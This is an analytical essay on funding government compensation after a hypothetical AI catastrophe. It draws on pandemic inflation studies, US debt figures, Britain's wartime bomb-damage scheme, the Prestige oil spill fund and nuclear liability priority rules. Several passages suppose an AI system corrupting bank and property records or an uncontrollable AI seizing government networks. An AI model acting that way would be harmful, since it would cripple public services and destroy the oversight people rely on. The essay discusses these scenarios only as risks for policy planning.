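Annual inflation in the United States peaked at 9.1 percent in June 2022. Estimates of how much of it came from pandemic spending vary widely, partly because researchers have measured different things.

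Òscar Jordà and three colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco compared the United States with other rich countries in *Why Is U.S. Inflation Higher than in Other Countries?* (2022). Inflation had been similar across these countries before the pandemic, but in 2021 it rose more in the United States. American households' after-tax income had also risen much more, because of the relief payments. The economists used that difference in income to measure the extra support, and estimated that this support had added about 3 percentage points to American inflation by the end of 2021. They also warned that without the spending the economy might have fallen into deflation.

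The comparison controls for causes that all these countries shared, such as clogged ports. But it would wrongly attribute to the relief payments the effects of anything else that was specific to the United States in 2021.

Robert Barro and Francesco Bianchi tested a theory like Cochrane's in *Fiscal Influences on Inflation in OECD Countries, 2020–2023* (2023). For each country, they divided the rise in government spending relative to GDP by the size of the public debt and by the average time until the debt fell due. They did this because a given amount of inflation wipes out more value when a country has a large stock of long-term debt, so that country needs less inflation to cover the same spending. Countries where this measure was higher had more inflation. Their estimates imply that inflation paid for 40 to 50 percent of the extra spending by reducing the real value of government debt.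 Present or future taxes and spending cuts would have to cover the rest.

That result rests on only 21 observations, because the countries that use the euro count as one. Russia's invasion of Ukraine also raised energy prices much more in some countries than in others, which makes the effect of spending harder to isolate.

Other research attributes more of the inflation to shortages. In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2023), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard used a model of wages, prices and expectations to trace most of the early surge to energy and food prices and to shortages of goods such as cars. They found that an overheated job market contributed little at first, but expected its effect to last longer. Adam Shapiro of the San Francisco Fed sorted products by whether prices and quantities sold moved in the same direction, which points to demand, or in opposite directions,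 which points to supply. In mid-2022, Shapiro attributed about half of the excess inflation to supply and about a third to demand.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A shortage of cars raises prices more when many households have just received money to buy them, so relief payments may have caused part of what Bernanke and Blanchard call a shortage. It is fairly safe to conclude that the spending added a few percentage points to American inflation and that holders of federal debt bore a substantial part of the cost, because the United States paid them the full amount it had promised in dollars that were worth less.

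### The federal budget in 2026

The United States would enter its next emergency with more debt than it had in 2020 and much higher interest costs.

| Measure | Before or during the pandemic | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Debt held by the public, share of GDP | 79% (2019) | 101% |
| Yearly net interest | $0.35 trillion (2020) | $1.05 trillion |
| Net interest as a share of revenue | 10% (2020) | 19% |

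CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that the debt will pass its 1946 record of 106 percent of GDP and reach 120 percent in 2036. American Action Forum's *CBO projects troubling long term budget outlook* notes that CBO expects 175 percent by 2056. These projections assume that current laws stay in place, and they include no catastrophe.

The three largest rating agencies have all removed the United States from their top grade: S&P in 2011, Fitch in 2023 and Moody's in May 2025. Moody's cited more than a decade of rising debt and interest costs. Each agency lowered its rating by only one step, which still left the country among the safest borrowers in the world.

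Investors also continue to lend to the Treasury, which borrowed more than $100 billion a week in October 2026, according to *After a summer of reorganizing public debt* (Pringle, 2026). At that pace it would borrow $980 billion in less than ten weeks. This is reassuring about the worked example's federal layer, though the Treasury would have to raise that money on top of its normal borrowing.

The larger change since 2020 is the rise in interest rates. The government could then borrow for ten years at less than 1 percent, and now it pays an average of about 3.3 percent on its debt. Interest on the $5.13 trillion of pandemic relief would be $51 billion a year at 1 percent and about $170 billion at 3.3 percent.

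### The test losses on the same scale

The table adds the worked example's payments to today's federal debt. CBO's figures imply a GDP of $31.9 trillion, slightly more than the round $30 trillion used in the example so far. The last column assumes that the catastrophe also shrinks the economy by a tenth.

| Loss and response | Federal payment | Compared with the six pandemic laws | Debt, if GDP is unchanged | Debt, if GDP falls 10% |
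|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $480 billion | 9% | 102% of GDP | 113% of GDP |
| $5 trillion or $40 trillion, ceiling kept | $980 billion | 19% | 104% | 115% |
| $5 trillion, ceiling abandoned | $4.98 trillion | 97% | 116% | 129% |
| $40 trillion, ceiling abandoned | $39.98 trillion | nearly 8 times | 226% | 251% |

The United States could almost certainly pay $980 billion. Covering a $5 trillion loss above industry's share would cost about as much as the pandemic laws did, and less as a share of GDP. The government could probably borrow that much too, but given the inflation that began in 2021, it could not count on avoiding inflation again.

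At 4 percent, interest on $40 trillion of new debt would add $1.6 trillion a year, bringing total interest to about half of federal revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimated in 2023 that investors would stop financing American debt at about 200 percent of GDP, even on favorable assumptions. Japan has exceeded that level by one measure, but it did so gradually, at interest rates near zero and mostly with its own citizens' savings. The United States would have to do it within a few years of a disaster. It could pay out $40 trillion only by letting inflation destroy much of the money's value.

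For the smaller payments, the damage to the economy hurts public finances more than the indemnity does. Paying $980 billion adds about 3 percentage points to the debt ratio, while a 10 percent fall in GDP adds about 11. If tax revenue fell in proportion, the government would also lose $540 billion a year, and within two years that loss would exceed the entire federal layer.

### A crisis that left most of the economy working

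The pandemic did far less damage to the government's ability to collect taxes and make payments than an AI catastrophe might. US real GDP fell by 2.2 percent in 2020 and grew by 6.1 percent in 2021. Federal revenue fell by about 1 percent in 2020 and then rose strongly. Many people worked from home, factories and power stations were intact, and banks could receive 159 million government payments within weeks. An AI system that disabled the electricity grid or corrupted bank records would leave the government with less to tax and no quick way to pay people.

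Relief in 2020 also replaced lost income, whereas an indemnity pays damages, which can be far larger. The pandemic killed more than a million Americans, and the main federal payment for a death was up to $9,000 toward the funeral. If an AI developer had been legally responsible and courts had awarded each family $1 million, the deaths alone would have cost $1 trillion and used up the worked example's ceiling. Trout and colleagues estimate the pandemic's total cost at $20 trillion, about four times what Congress spent on relief.

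Congress could also stop passing relief laws, as it did after March 2021. Under an indemnity, the government would owe the damages even if inflation were already high.

In some respects, an AI backstop might be easier to fund than the pandemic response was. During the pandemic, nearly every country was borrowing at once, and almost every business needed help. A $500 billion failure confined to one industry would leave most taxpayers and lenders unharmed, and the Treasury could finance it much more easily than it financed its spending in 2020.

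But each dollar of government payments could carry a higher inflation risk after a destructive event than it did in the pandemic. The restaurants and airlines that closed in 2020 still had undamaged kitchens and planes, so they could serve customers again when people had money to spend. If a catastrophe destroys equipment or kills workers, people would spend the same payments on a smaller supply of goods. If the event also damaged the state that insured against it, the state would need the same workers and materials as the victims to rebuild its offices, networks and defenses.

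## Britain's war damage scheme and an insurer hit by the disaster it insures

In the winter of 1940–41, while German bombers were attacking its cities and an invasion was still possible, the British government promised to pay for bomb damage to most of the country's buildings. Few governments have insured people against an event that could also have destroyed the government itself. Britain kept the promise, partly by making owners wait for their money, and paid about £1.3 billion for land and buildings over more than twenty years.

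### Why insurers refused

In 1936 underwriters at Lloyd's stopped covering war damage to property on land in Britain. Insurance companies already refused to cover it, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (1936). By October 1937 some 300 companies from many countries had agreed to decline war risks, saying they could not estimate the right premium (*War Insurance*, Hawke's Bay Herald-Tribune, 1937). Nobody had useful data on how much damage modern bombers would do, and one bombing campaign could destroy thousands of insured buildings.

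The government was no more willing. In May 1937 a minister told Parliament that rearmament was the best protection, and that owners might receive "such compensation as may be possible at that time" (Hansard (1937)). In January 1939 the chancellor, Sir John Simon, accepted that the whole community should share the losses but refused to commit to "so vague and indeterminate a liability" (Hansard (1939)). He offered a contribution after the war, once officials knew the total losses. It would cover losses in full up to a limit and a declining share above it. Injured civilians would receive compensation at roughly the rates for a private soldier rather than the damages a court might award.

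Heavy bombing began in August 1940, and in October Winston Churchill announced a full scheme. Simon's successor, Sir Kingsley Wood, introduced the bill that became the War Damage Act 1941. It covered damage from the first day of the war, including damage to buildings that bombs had already destroyed. Wood argued that it would support credit as well as help owners (Hansard (1940)), since lenders held mortgages on many of the buildings at risk.

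This history supports Trout's argument that governments cannot credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster. British ministers rejected an open commitment for more than three years, but changed their minds within about two months of heavy bombing.

### What owners paid and received

Owners paid 10 percent of a property's annual value, as already assessed for income tax, in each of five years. A house with an annual value of £40 cost its owner £4 a year wherever it stood. Farms paid a quarter of the normal rate because most of their value was in the land. An ordinary insurer would have charged more for a valuable house or one near the London docks, but Wood could not, because officials would have had to value 13 million properties in the middle of a war.

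Wood expected these contributions to raise about £200 million. The government would pay the next £200 million of damage and split anything above £400 million equally with owners. Contributions went into the government's general account rather than a separate fund, and Parliament voted the money for compensation (Hansard (1941)).

A new War Damage Commission paid claims under these rules:

- For a building worth repairing, it paid the actual cost at the prices of the day, once the owner had done the work.
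- For a destroyed building, it paid the value as of March 1939. The money came after the war, with interest of 2.5 percent a year from the date of the damage.
- Owners who had lost a home or business premises could get an advance of up to £800.

A building counted as destroyed if repairs would cost more than they would add to the value of the bare site. When Parliament was closing the scheme, Lord Silsoe, the Commission's first chairman, told the House of Lords that only about one damaged property in 20 fell into this group (Hansard (1964)).

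The difference between the rules mattered because prices rose. Silsoe reported that the £1.3 billion would have been about £650 million at pre-war costs, so costs had doubled on average. Owners of destroyed buildings would have lost heavily if the government had paid them only 1939 values. The Act let the Treasury raise their payments, and in 1947 the Treasury added 45 or 60 percent. If a bomb in 1941 destroyed a house worth £1,000 before the war, excluding the land, the owner would receive about £1,670 with the 45 percent increase and six years' interest. A neighbor whose repairs would have cost £1,000 before the war would receive about £2,000 on average.

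The 1961 White Paper on closing the scheme gives totals for the related insurance of belongings (in a copy published by the German language institute IDS Mannheim). The figure for buildings comes from the 1964 debates.

| Property | Collected from owners | Paid in compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | about £200 million | about £1,300 million |
| Business equipment | £77 million | £93 million |
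| Household goods | £16 million | £116 million |

Every household had some free cover for its goods, which explains most of the gap in the last row. Interest on the two insurance schemes cost another £21 million.

Under Wood's original formula, owners would have paid £650 million toward the £1.3 billion for buildings. They paid less than a third of that. The Act let the Treasury demand more if the Commons agreed, but in 1946 the government confirmed that it would levy no further contributions and would meet the rest from general revenue (Hansard (1946)). CBO has warned that American lawmakers might likewise hesitate to collect terrorism charges after a very large attack. A plan to recover $980 billion from industry after an AI catastrophe could meet the same reluctance.

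### Why the promise held

Few houses could have been rebuilt in 1941, however much the government paid, because the war effort needed the builders, timber and steel. Large cash payments would mainly have set owners bidding against each other, and against the government, for what little was left. The Commission therefore paid for repairs only when they were finished, and owners needed official permission to start major work. The 1961 White Paper credits this rule with getting buildings repaired without the inflation that mass cash payments would have caused.

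By March 1945, weeks before the war in Europe ended, the Commission had paid £230 million, less than a fifth of the eventual total. Its busiest year ended in March 1948, when it paid £220 million, roughly 2 percent of GDP. It had paid £856 million by the end of 1949, and annual payments then fell from £92 million in 1950 to £38 million in 1953 (Hansard (1954)). Claims still cost £8.5 million in 1960–61, according to Hansard's *War Damage Commission Dissolution*.

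Waiting was expensive for the government as well as for victims. In 1946 ministers expected the total to reach about £750 million. The final figure was much higher, largely because the government had promised to pay whatever repairs cost when owners carried them out. Inflation therefore did not reduce the real value of the payments it delayed.

The scheme also needed a working bureaucracy. Bombs damaged about one property in four, but tax officials still had the assessments on which contributions were based. Government valuers could still estimate what a destroyed house had been worth in 1939. The Commission employed up to 2,500 people, some too old for war work and others waiting to be called up. They and the valuers decided about 200,000 claims for lost value. Owners appealed against only 300 of these decisions and won 100 of the appeals.

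Above all, the promise held because Britain survived. Silsoe thought the finest part of the scheme was "the grand concept that we would win the war". If Germany had won, the promise would have been worthless, because owners would have had claims against a government that no longer controlled its taxes or its currency. It was still useful in 1941, since a lender who expected Britain to survive could treat a bombed house as security for its mortgage.

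Britain survived the war but did not pay every war claim. The companies whose installations British forces had destroyed in Burma, and others with similar claims, wanted about £84 million including simple interest (Hansard's *War Damage Bill*). Parliament cancelled their right to the money even though the government could have afforded it, since the total was about 6 percent of what it had paid for buildings at home.

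### The American scheme

The United States at first insured property against enemy attack for free. Soon after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the government set up a corporation with $100 million to provide this cover. According to Time's *Insurance Bad Risks Good Record*, the corporation had paid only $327,000 by the time of the article, for losses in places such as Hawaii and the Aleutian Islands, and expected to owe perhaps $4 million or $5 million for Guam.

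In March 1942 Congress replaced it with the War Damage Corporation, which was backed by $1 billion and charged premiums. Private insurers sold and administered the policies for a commission. They also covered 10 percent of any losses above the net premiums, according to PropertyCasualty360's *FDR Covered War Risks So Why Can't Pres Bush* (2006). The government covered the other 90 percent.

Enemy attacks did very little damage to the American mainland, where most of the insured property stood. The Globalist's *Insuring Against Terror* puts premiums at $544 million and says that the corporation "disbursed" $386 million before mid-1947. The $386 million looks far too high for insured damage on the mainland and may include expenses, refunds or money returned to the Treasury. Either way, premiums exceeded what the corporation paid out.

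The American scheme's good results are little evidence of whether the United States could have paid much larger claims. Bombers did not reach its factories or tax offices, so the events that produced the claims did not also leave the government short of money. Britain's scheme lost more than £1 billion, but it is much better evidence that a damaged state can pay what it promised.

### A formula for the correlated guarantor

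Wartime Britain was a correlated guarantor, meaning that the disaster it insured against also weakened its ability to pay claims. Ireland had the same problem in 2008, though less severely, and an AI catastrophe could put the United States in the same position.

Let L be the total loss, A the part that industry pays and C the ceiling. Let K(L) be the most the state can raise for victims after a loss of that size, while still paying its other debts and running essential services. K falls as L rises. For any loss above A:

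State's payment = the smaller of [min(L, C) − A] and K(L)

The first amount is what the state promised, and the second is what it can pay. In the worked example, A is $20 billion and C is $1 trillion, so the state promises at most $980 billion.

Now suppose Congress removes the ceiling. The next table uses an invented capacity of $8 trillion, which falls by 10 cents for every dollar of loss. In trillions of dollars, the capacity after a loss of L is K(L) = 8 − 0.1 × L.

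| Total loss | State owes without a ceiling | State can raise | State pays | Paid per dollar of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | $4.98 trillion | $7.5 trillion | $4.98 trillion | nearly $1 |
| $7.3 trillion | $7.28 trillion | $7.27 trillion | $7.27 trillion | nearly $1 |
| $20 trillion | $19.98 trillion | $6 trillion | $6 trillion | 30 cents |
| $40 trillion | $39.98 trillion | $4 trillion | $4 trillion | 10 cents |
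| $80 trillion | $79.98 trillion | nothing | nothing | nothing |

A government with a fixed capacity of $8 trillion would pay 20 cents on the dollar after the $40 trillion loss. Damage to the state halves that payout. Once losses exceed about $7.3 trillion, victims of a larger disaster receive less money in total, as well as a smaller share of what they lost.

With the $1 trillion ceiling back in place, this state could pay its full $980 billion share for any loss up to about $70 trillion. The ceiling therefore makes the state's promise far more reliable. But after a $40 trillion loss, victims would be owed only 2.5 cents on the dollar, including industry's share, even though the state could have paid about 10 cents. Congress could still choose to pay more than the state owed.

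A higher starting capacity would move the turning point but not remove it. The harder problem is that K depends on what the disaster damages as well as its cost in dollars. A drug badly designed by an AI system might injure people for decades without affecting banks or tax offices. A cyberattack with a smaller total cost might stop the government from paying anyone for months.

### What an AI catastrophe could do to the state

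Tax revenue would fall in almost any large disaster, but by much less if the damage stayed within one industry. An engineered pandemic that killed or disabled millions of workers would reduce revenue for years and raise spending on hospitals and disability benefits.

A financial crash could also reduce revenue, especially if the catastrophe led courts or regulators to shut down widely used models. Investors have lent heavily to fund data centers for those models. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes this borrowing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that trouble in one market is now more likely to spread to others. Large technology companies' AI-related bond sales will exceed $305 billion this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale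 and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank also notes that government debt is rising relative to GDP worldwide, which leaves governments less able to respond to a shock.

An AI catastrophe could hurt the developers that owe the first $20 billion, the investors who hold their bonds and the government that owes the next $980 billion. The Bank of England's governor, Andrew Bailey, has said the AI investment boom could threaten financial stability if the public loses trust in AI (EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026)). A catastrophe could well cause that loss of trust.

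This is evidence of shared exposure, but it does not show how much K would fall. The Bank assessed financial markets and found Britain's banks resilient. It did not estimate whether a government could pay an AI indemnity. Frightened investors might even sell technology bonds and buy government ones, which would make it cheaper for the Treasury to borrow.

The payment system is a separate weak point. The same report says that more capable AI agents have made cyber and operational failures a more prominent threat to financial stability, and that institutions increasingly depend on the same technologies and providers. If an attack disabled banks across the country, the Treasury could have the $980 billion and be unable to pay victims.

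Damage to public records might last longer. Britain's scheme depended on old tax assessments and on valuers who could work out a building's prewar value. If an AI system had altered property registers, medical files and bank balances, officials might not know who owned what, or which copy of a record to trust. AI tools could also produce convincing false claims faster than staff could check them. The government would still owe the same amount, but it could not safely pay until it had rebuilt the records.

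In the worst cases, the disaster would hit the government itself. Officials might be dead, or an uncontrollable AI system might have taken over the networks they needed to tax, borrow or give orders. Trout's footnote about existential risks covers the extreme case, in which no one is left to pay or to claim. In a less extreme case, most claimants would survive but the government that promised to pay them would not, a risk Britain faced in 1940.

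A sensible scheme would depend on whether the government could still tax, borrow and make payments within a few years of the disaster. If it could, it could owe compensation and pay it late. If it could not, the indemnity would give victims nothing, and public money would do more good by preventing the event. British ministers reasoned similarly in 1937, when they called rearmament the best protection against air raids. Rearmament did protect Britain against defeat, but it did not compensate the owners of 3.5 million damaged properties.

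### Reserves, payment in kind and deferral

One remedy is for the government to hold assets that would keep their value in the disaster, such as gold or foreign government bonds. An insurer does much the same when it avoids investing in the buildings it insures. The United States owns about 261 million ounces of gold. At $4,000 an ounce, that would be worth just over $1 trillion, though selling it quickly would drive down the price.

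New reserves would be expensive for such a rare event. If the government borrowed $980 billion and bought foreign bonds that earned one percentage point less than it paid in interest, it would lose $9.8 billion a year, ten times the scheme's expected yearly cost if the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 each year. The reserves might also fail when needed, because companies in many countries use the same AI models and a global disaster could weaken foreign governments too. Britain had nearly run out of gold and dollars by early 1941 and came to depend on American supplies. A smaller reserve for urgent imports, such as medicines and electrical equipment, is easier to justify. Governments could also pool the risk, though pooling helps less when the same event hits all of them.

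Payment in kind means giving victims goods or services instead of money. British local authorities carried out about £300 million of repairs, and the Commission reimbursed them. After an AI catastrophe, the government could treat injured people, restore power or house families directly, even if banks were closed or prices were rising quickly. It could prepare by storing spare transformers, which manufacturers take years to deliver, and by keeping paper or offline copies of important records.

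But payment in kind would use the same doctors and engineers that everyone else needed. It also cannot replace a dead parent's income, and it lets officials decide what a victim should have. It works best as an early part of compensation, with its value deducted from the later cash payment.

Deferral does the most to bring a large promise within reach, because a damaged economy can recover while claimants wait. Suppose the United States paid victims 2 percent of a $30 trillion GDP each year, about the share Britain paid in its busiest year. That comes to $600 billion. Leaving out interest and growth, it would cover:

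- the worked example's $980 billion in less than two years
- $4.98 trillion, for a $5 trillion loss without the ceiling, in a little over eight years
- $39.98 trillion, for a $40 trillion loss without the ceiling, in about 67 years

Many victims of the largest loss would die before they were paid. For them, a deferred claim would be little better than a default.

Delay also hurts poorer victims most, because they cannot pay for repairs or treatment while they wait. Britain's £800 advances were meant for them, and the early payments suggested for the AI scheme would serve the same purpose. Paying only for finished work would help prevent fraud, since an inspector can look at a repaired building, but it would not help someone who had lost a job or a relative.

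A government could abuse the right to defer, particularly when a cash budget makes a delayed payment look like a saving. An AI statute should specify who can declare a delay, what shortage or damage justifies it and when it must end. Claims for repairs should rise with repair costs, as Britain's did. Other claims should earn at least the interest rate the government pays its ordinary lenders, so that delaying payment to victims is no cheaper than borrowing.

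## The Prestige oil spill and how money is shared when claims exceed the ceiling

If valid claims exceed a scheme's ceiling, the available money has to be divided among the claimants. An international fund had to do this after the oil tanker *Prestige* sank off Spain in November 2002. About €171.5 million was available for losses that governments put at close to €1 billion, and at first the fund paid claimants 15 cents on the euro.

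### The spill and the ceiling

The *Prestige* was carrying about 77,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil when it began to leak in bad weather off Galicia, in northwestern Spain. Spanish officials refused it shelter in a port and had it towed away from the coast. Six days after the first leak, it broke in two and sank. About 63,000 tonnes of oil escaped and polluted about 1,900 kilometers of Spanish and French shoreline. Officials banned almost all fishing along about 90 percent of Galicia's coast.

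Under a 1992 treaty, a tanker's owner must pay for oil pollution even if nobody proves fault, but only up to a limit based on the ship's size. For the *Prestige* the limit was €22.8 million. The 1992 Fund, which collects its money from companies that receive oil by sea, pays for losses above the owner's limit. The owner and the Fund together could pay at most €171.5 million, the value of 135 million special drawing rights (an IMF unit based on several major currencies).

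### Why the fund paid only 15 percent

The fund's director set out the calculation in the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2003) (IOPC stands for International Oil Pollution Compensation):

- In May 2003 Spain and France estimated their losses at €766 million to €870 million.
- The director added about €40 million for Spanish tourism and €100 million as a safety margin, for a total of roughly €1 billion.
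- €171.5 million ÷ €1 billion is about 17 percent, which the director rounded down to 15.

The fund had to choose a percentage before it knew the total losses. If it had paid half of each claim, the money would have run out after the first €343 million of losses, and later claimants would have received nothing. Recovering overpayments from thousands of fishermen would have been slow and unpopular. So the fund set the percentage by dividing the available money by a cautious estimate of total losses, and planned to pay more later if losses turned out lower. It had raised payments from 80 to 100 percent in this way after the earlier *Erika* tanker spill off France, according to Liability Risk and Insurance's *Fund agrees to pay 100% of Erika claims*.

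France's environment minister went on television to condemn the 15 percent limit on payments as premature (Liability Risk and Insurance's *Prestige payments limited*). Some of the fund's member states agreed that the limit was very low, but thought it could still help small businesses. By October the director's cautious estimate of losses had risen to €1.1 billion, and the limit no longer looked overcautious.

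The owner's €22.8 million was unavailable for much longer. The ship's insurer, a mutual called the London P&I Club, would normally have paid victims directly up to the owner's limit. Its lawyers warned that Spanish courts might ignore those payments and make it pay the same amount again, so the club deposited the money with a criminal court instead. A court ordered its distribution only in November 2019.

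### Spain paid first and France stood last in line

Fishermen who could not work needed money sooner than the fund could provide it. Spanish authorities paid people affected by the fishing bans about €40 a day, and in June 2003 the government offered to compensate victims in full. Victims who accepted gave up all other claims over the spill and transferred their rights to the state, which could then claim from the fund. By May 2005 Spain had paid about €88 million to some 19,500 fishery workers, an average of €4,500 each, according to the IOPC Funds' *Incidents Involving the 1992 Fund* (2005).

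"In full" meant the loss that assessors accepted, which could be much less than a victim claimed. In one group of 148 claims, experts accepted €1.5 million of the €10 million requested.

Victims in France kept their own claims, but the French state advanced €1.15 million to 175 people in fishing and shellfish harvesting, who had to repay it out of their money from the fund. The state also agreed to collect nothing for its own clean-up costs until the fund had paid every other claimant in France.

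These arrangements helped the fund double its payments in 2006. IOPC Funds (2016) explains that the director replaced the total that people might claim, about €1.05 billion, with an estimate of what they could prove, €573 million. Dividing €171.5 million by that figure gives 30 percent. But courts might later accept more claims than the director expected, so the fund asked the three governments for protection against overpaying. Spain provided a bank guarantee and promised to compensate every claimant in Spain, and France agreed that its own claims would be paid last. Portugal declined to provide a guarantee and received 15 percent.

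The fund's assessors eventually accepted about a third of what claimants had asked for:

| Claimant | Claimed | Accepted by the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish government | €984.8 million | €300.2 million |
| Others in Spain | about €52 million | €3.9 million |
| French government | €67.5 million | €42.2 million |
| Others in France | about €42 million | €19 million |
| Portuguese government | €4.3 million | €2.2 million |

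The assessors thought Spain's clean-up had used more people and equipment, for longer, than the pollution justified. They also found that some of its payments to fishing communities were aid, which people received regardless of their losses. €171.5 million would have covered nearly 47 percent of valid claims on the fund's figures, but only 15 percent on the claimants' figures. So deciding which claims are valid can affect the payout as much as setting the ceiling.

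### What the courts awarded

In 2013 a Spanish criminal court acquitted the ship's master and awarded victims nothing. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in January 2016. It convicted the master of an environmental crime, held that the owner had lost its liability limit by acting recklessly, and made the insurer liable up to its policy limit of $1 billion. The fund's director called the ruling on the insurer a clear breach of the treaty, which lets an insurer keep the liability limit even when the owner loses it.

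The court fixed the amounts in December 2018. After corrections they came to €1,439 million, of which €885 million was for pollution damage and €554 million for harm to nature and "moral" damage, such as fear and anger. The fund had to contribute only to the pollution damage. Its final payment level was 15.22 percent, almost the same as its starting level in 2003 (IOPC Funds, 2022). The guarantees had been necessary because paying everyone 30 percent unconditionally would have taken about twice what the fund could afford.

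The court has since distributed €51.7 million, some of it to the Spanish and French governments. It has had trouble distributing another €39,000, which claimants have until 2042 to collect.

Collecting the extra money from the insurer has been harder and slower than setting aside the ceiling. Spain obtained a judgment against the insurer for more than €855 million in 2019, according to the law firm HFW. But the policy sent disputes to arbitration in London and said the insurer had to pay only after the shipowner had paid. The two sides have fought over the judgment in English courts ever since. In June 2026 insurers told the UK Supreme Court that Spain owed them compensation for breaching the arbitration agreement, as Dourou reported in *Insurers Say Spain Owes Damages Over €855M Oil Spill Case* (2026).

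Spain also sued the American company that had certified the ship as seaworthy, and lost in 2012. The fund and France sued the same company in Bordeaux, where a court ruled in February 2025 that they had waited too long. Both have appealed, according to the IOPC Funds' *Siniestros que afectan a los FIDAC* (2025).

Governments responded to the shortage by creating a Supplementary Fund, which began work in 2005, too late for victims of the *Prestige*. It raises the total available for a spill to 750 million special drawing rights. At the exchange rate used for the *Prestige*, that would be about €953 million, enough to pay the €885 million in full. But countries must join the fund separately, and only 33 of the 1992 Fund's 122 members had done so by November 2025, according to Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*.

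### How nuclear laws divide a short fund

The oil fund gave every valid claim the same percentage unless a government agreed to wait. Laws on nuclear accidents offer more variety. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Priority Rules on Compensation for Nuclear Damage in National Legislation* (2026) compares them:

- **Equal shares.** Sweden and Finland reduce every claim by the same proportion.
- **Injury first.** The United Arab Emirates puts death and injury ahead of other losses. France does too, but the first payment follows its rules for workplace accidents. Any injury costs still unpaid then share the remaining money with property and other claims.
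- **A reserved share.** The Netherlands and Slovenia set aside two-thirds of the money for death and injury.
- **Money for late claims.** Slovakia reserves half the money for claims from the first six months, 30 percent for those from the next year and a half, and 20 percent for those made later, up to ten years after the accident.

Spain combines two of these ideas in a way that could hurt people with slow-developing illnesses. It pays death and injury claims first if victims file them within three years, but puts all later claims last. Someone whose cancer appeared after ten years would rank behind a business that had claimed for lost income within three years.

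Reserves for late claims have the opposite risk. Suppose Slovakia's rule applied to a $1 trillion fund, and people claimed $3 trillion in the first period, $1.5 trillion in the second and $0.5 trillion in the third. The three groups would receive about 17, 20 and 40 cents on the dollar. The last group would recover the largest share of its claims only because the drafters had expected more late claims.

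### What American law does

For American reactors, the rules are in section 170(o) of the Atomic Energy Act, part of the U.S. Code's *Indemnification and limitation of liability*. They apply once a federal court finds that damages may exceed the Price-Anderson ceiling:

1. Insurers and others responsible for paying cannot pay out more than 15 percent of the ceiling in total without the court's approval.
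2. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposes a plan for the rest. The plan must allocate money to injuries, property damage and possible illnesses that nobody has discovered yet, and rank claims where necessary.
3. The court approves the plan, changes it or adopts another, and decides each claimant's share.

The court can approve further payments before there is a plan if they are unlikely to interfere with it. Emergency payments count toward victims' final awards.

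The oil fund paid 15 percent of each claim, but section 170(o) limits early payments to 15 percent of all the money available. With a ceiling of $16.3 billion, that is about $2.4 billion. Congress chose the figure in 1966, without knowing how large the claims from a modern accident might be.

The law does not set an order of priority between injury and property claims, so a judge would have to choose one during the crisis. Judges would also find it hard to decide how much to reserve for illnesses that appear later. According to an article on Mondaq, such compensation could go to people whose illness had another cause and miss some whom the disaster made ill, and sorting out the claims would cost money.

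The U.S. terrorism insurance program has a simpler rule. If insured losses in a year exceed $100 billion, the Treasury sets one percentage and insurers apply it to each unsettled claim. For losses of $150 billion, it would be at most 67 percent. The Treasury said in *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program; Cap on Annual Liability* (2009) that it would start with a cautious percentage so that early claimants did not receive an unfairly large share. If it knew too little to choose one, it could pause payments for up to two weeks or set a low interim percentage and raise it later.

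People who settle before the Treasury acts keep their full payment, because officials thought it impractical to recover the money. The program therefore pays claims first come, first served for a short time, then treats claimants equally. It also gives injured workers no priority over owners of damaged buildings.

### Dividing $1 trillion among $5 trillion of claims

In the worked example, victims of a $5 trillion loss share $1 trillion, including $20 billion from industry. Suppose that $0.6 trillion of the claims are for death and injury and $4.4 trillion are for everything else. If death and injury claims are paid first, those victims receive the full $0.6 trillion. The remaining $0.4 trillion gives everyone else about 9 cents for each dollar claimed.

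| Rule | Death and injury | Other losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 20 cents | 20 cents |
| Injury first | $1 | 9 cents |
| First come, first served | $1 until the money runs out, then nothing | $1 until the money runs out, then nothing |
| State and local governments last, if $1 trillion of the other losses are theirs | 25 cents | 25 cents for private claimants, nothing for governments |

Compared with equal shares, the injury-first rule moves $480 billion from other claimants to the injured. Someone with $1 million of medical costs and lost wages would receive the full amount instead of $200,000. A family that lost a $300,000 house would receive about $27,000 instead of $60,000.

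That seems a fair exchange on the whole, since an injured person may be unable to earn a living, while companies can spread a loss among many shareholders. But it is hard on people whose home was most of what they owned, especially if their insurer had excluded AI damage. It would also encourage people to describe financial losses as psychological injuries. Health insurers that had paid for treatment might claim the money in their patients' place. Slovenia prevents this by ranking their claims with property damage.

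If injury claims were much larger, paying them first could leave nothing for anyone else. With $2 trillion of injury claims and $3 trillion of others, the injured would receive 50 cents on the dollar and the rest nothing. The Dutch rule would reserve two-thirds of the money for the injured and give them a proportional share of the final third, so they would receive about 38 cents on the dollar and everyone else about 8. A reserved share works better for an AI scheme because nobody can predict whether a catastrophe will mainly injure people or destroy property.

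Paying claims in the order they arrive is the hardest rule to defend, because it favors companies with lawyers and good records over people in hospital and encourages everyone to file before they know what they have lost.

### Paying quickly without paying too much

All the other rules require an estimate of total claims, and the safe payment depends on the highest plausible estimate. If officials thought that losses lay between $2 trillion and $5 trillion, they could safely pay only 20 cents on the dollar at first, though victims might eventually be due 50. Paying that share early would be manageable for losses within the $1 trillion ceiling, but it would use up the whole $1 trillion if losses reached $5 trillion. With a limit like the one in section 170(o), early payments would stop at $150 billion, or 3 cents per dollar lost if losses were $5 trillion.

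Paying every claimant the same percentage of their claim is a poor way to distribute that first $150 billion, because most of it would go to the largest claimants. It could instead give 50 million households $3,000 each, as Spain's daily payments supported fishermen before anyone had calculated their losses. Officials could deduct the $3,000 from later awards. Some people with small claims would receive more than their share, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of helping everyone else in time.

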